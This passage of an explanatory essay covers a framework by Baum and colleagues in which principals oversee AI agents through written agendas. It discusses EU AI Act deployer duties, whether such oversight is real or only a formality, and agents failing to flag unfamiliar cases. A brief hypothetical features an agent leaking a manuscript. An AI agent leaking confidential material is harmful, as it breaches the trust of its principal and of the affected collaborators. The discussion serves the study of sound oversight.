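It is also somewhat unclear who has to do the work. Gardhouse and colleagues say that the Act does not clearly require deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. Baum and colleagues suggest that writing an agenda could be part of the deployer's duty to take appropriate measures to use a system according to its instructions. Their reading is most plausible if the provider's instructions call for an agenda. Otherwise, a deployer could more easily argue that the duty does not include writing one. Writing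 an agenda might also count as a "substantial modification", which would give the deployer a provider's obligations, but the law on this is unsettled.

Article 14 may not apply to the secretary agent. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An agent that arranges meetings is probably not high-risk, but it could be if it also screens job applicants. The analyst should therefore check the law again whenever the principal gives an agent a new kind of task.

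### Can an agenda give real control?

One objection is that an agenda may create only an illusion of control. An organisation could write a thoughtful document, hold regular inspections and file the reports without affecting what the agent does. Baum and colleagues concede that nothing in their framework prevents this, but reply that it makes the illusion easier to detect, because an observer can ask whether the agenda contains real reasons and whether anyone compares it with the agent's behaviour over time. The principal also remains answerable even if she completed all the paperwork. A practical test is to look for an inspection that changed the agenda, and then for a change in the agenda that altered the agent's behaviour. If an organisation can find neither after months of use, its oversight is probably a formality.

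A second objection is that nobody can foresee every case. Baum and colleagues agree, so they do not require a complete agenda. The principal writes what she can, tests it, tells the agent to hand back unfamiliar cases, and revises the agenda after each inspection.

This is a good reply for mistakes that people can repair, but learning from an irreparable mistake does not help the first person harmed. The agent also has to recognise unfamiliar cases in order to hand them back, much as the overtaking car would have to know that it had missed a motorcyclist. Baum and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kilov and colleagues in which language models handled clearly presented ethical problems well but struggled to separate morally relevant facts from irrelevant detail. Newer models may do better, but a principal should test this ability on her own correspondence before relying on it.

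In reply to the concern that the framework also blames people for bad luck, Baum and colleagues say that people are answerable for what their agents do, whether it turns out well or badly. If two research leaders write identical agendas and only one has an agent that leaks a manuscript, luck affects which questions each has to answer. But a leader who could not reasonably have foreseen the leak has an excuse and does not deserve blame.

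The distinction is sound, but it may be hard to maintain after an accident, when a gap in the agenda looks obvious to everyone. The unlucky leader also has to explain herself to an angry collaborator, a burden even if she is eventually excused. If she had kept dated versions of the agenda, with a note of what she knew when she wrote each one, an assessor could judge her decisions by the information she had at the time.
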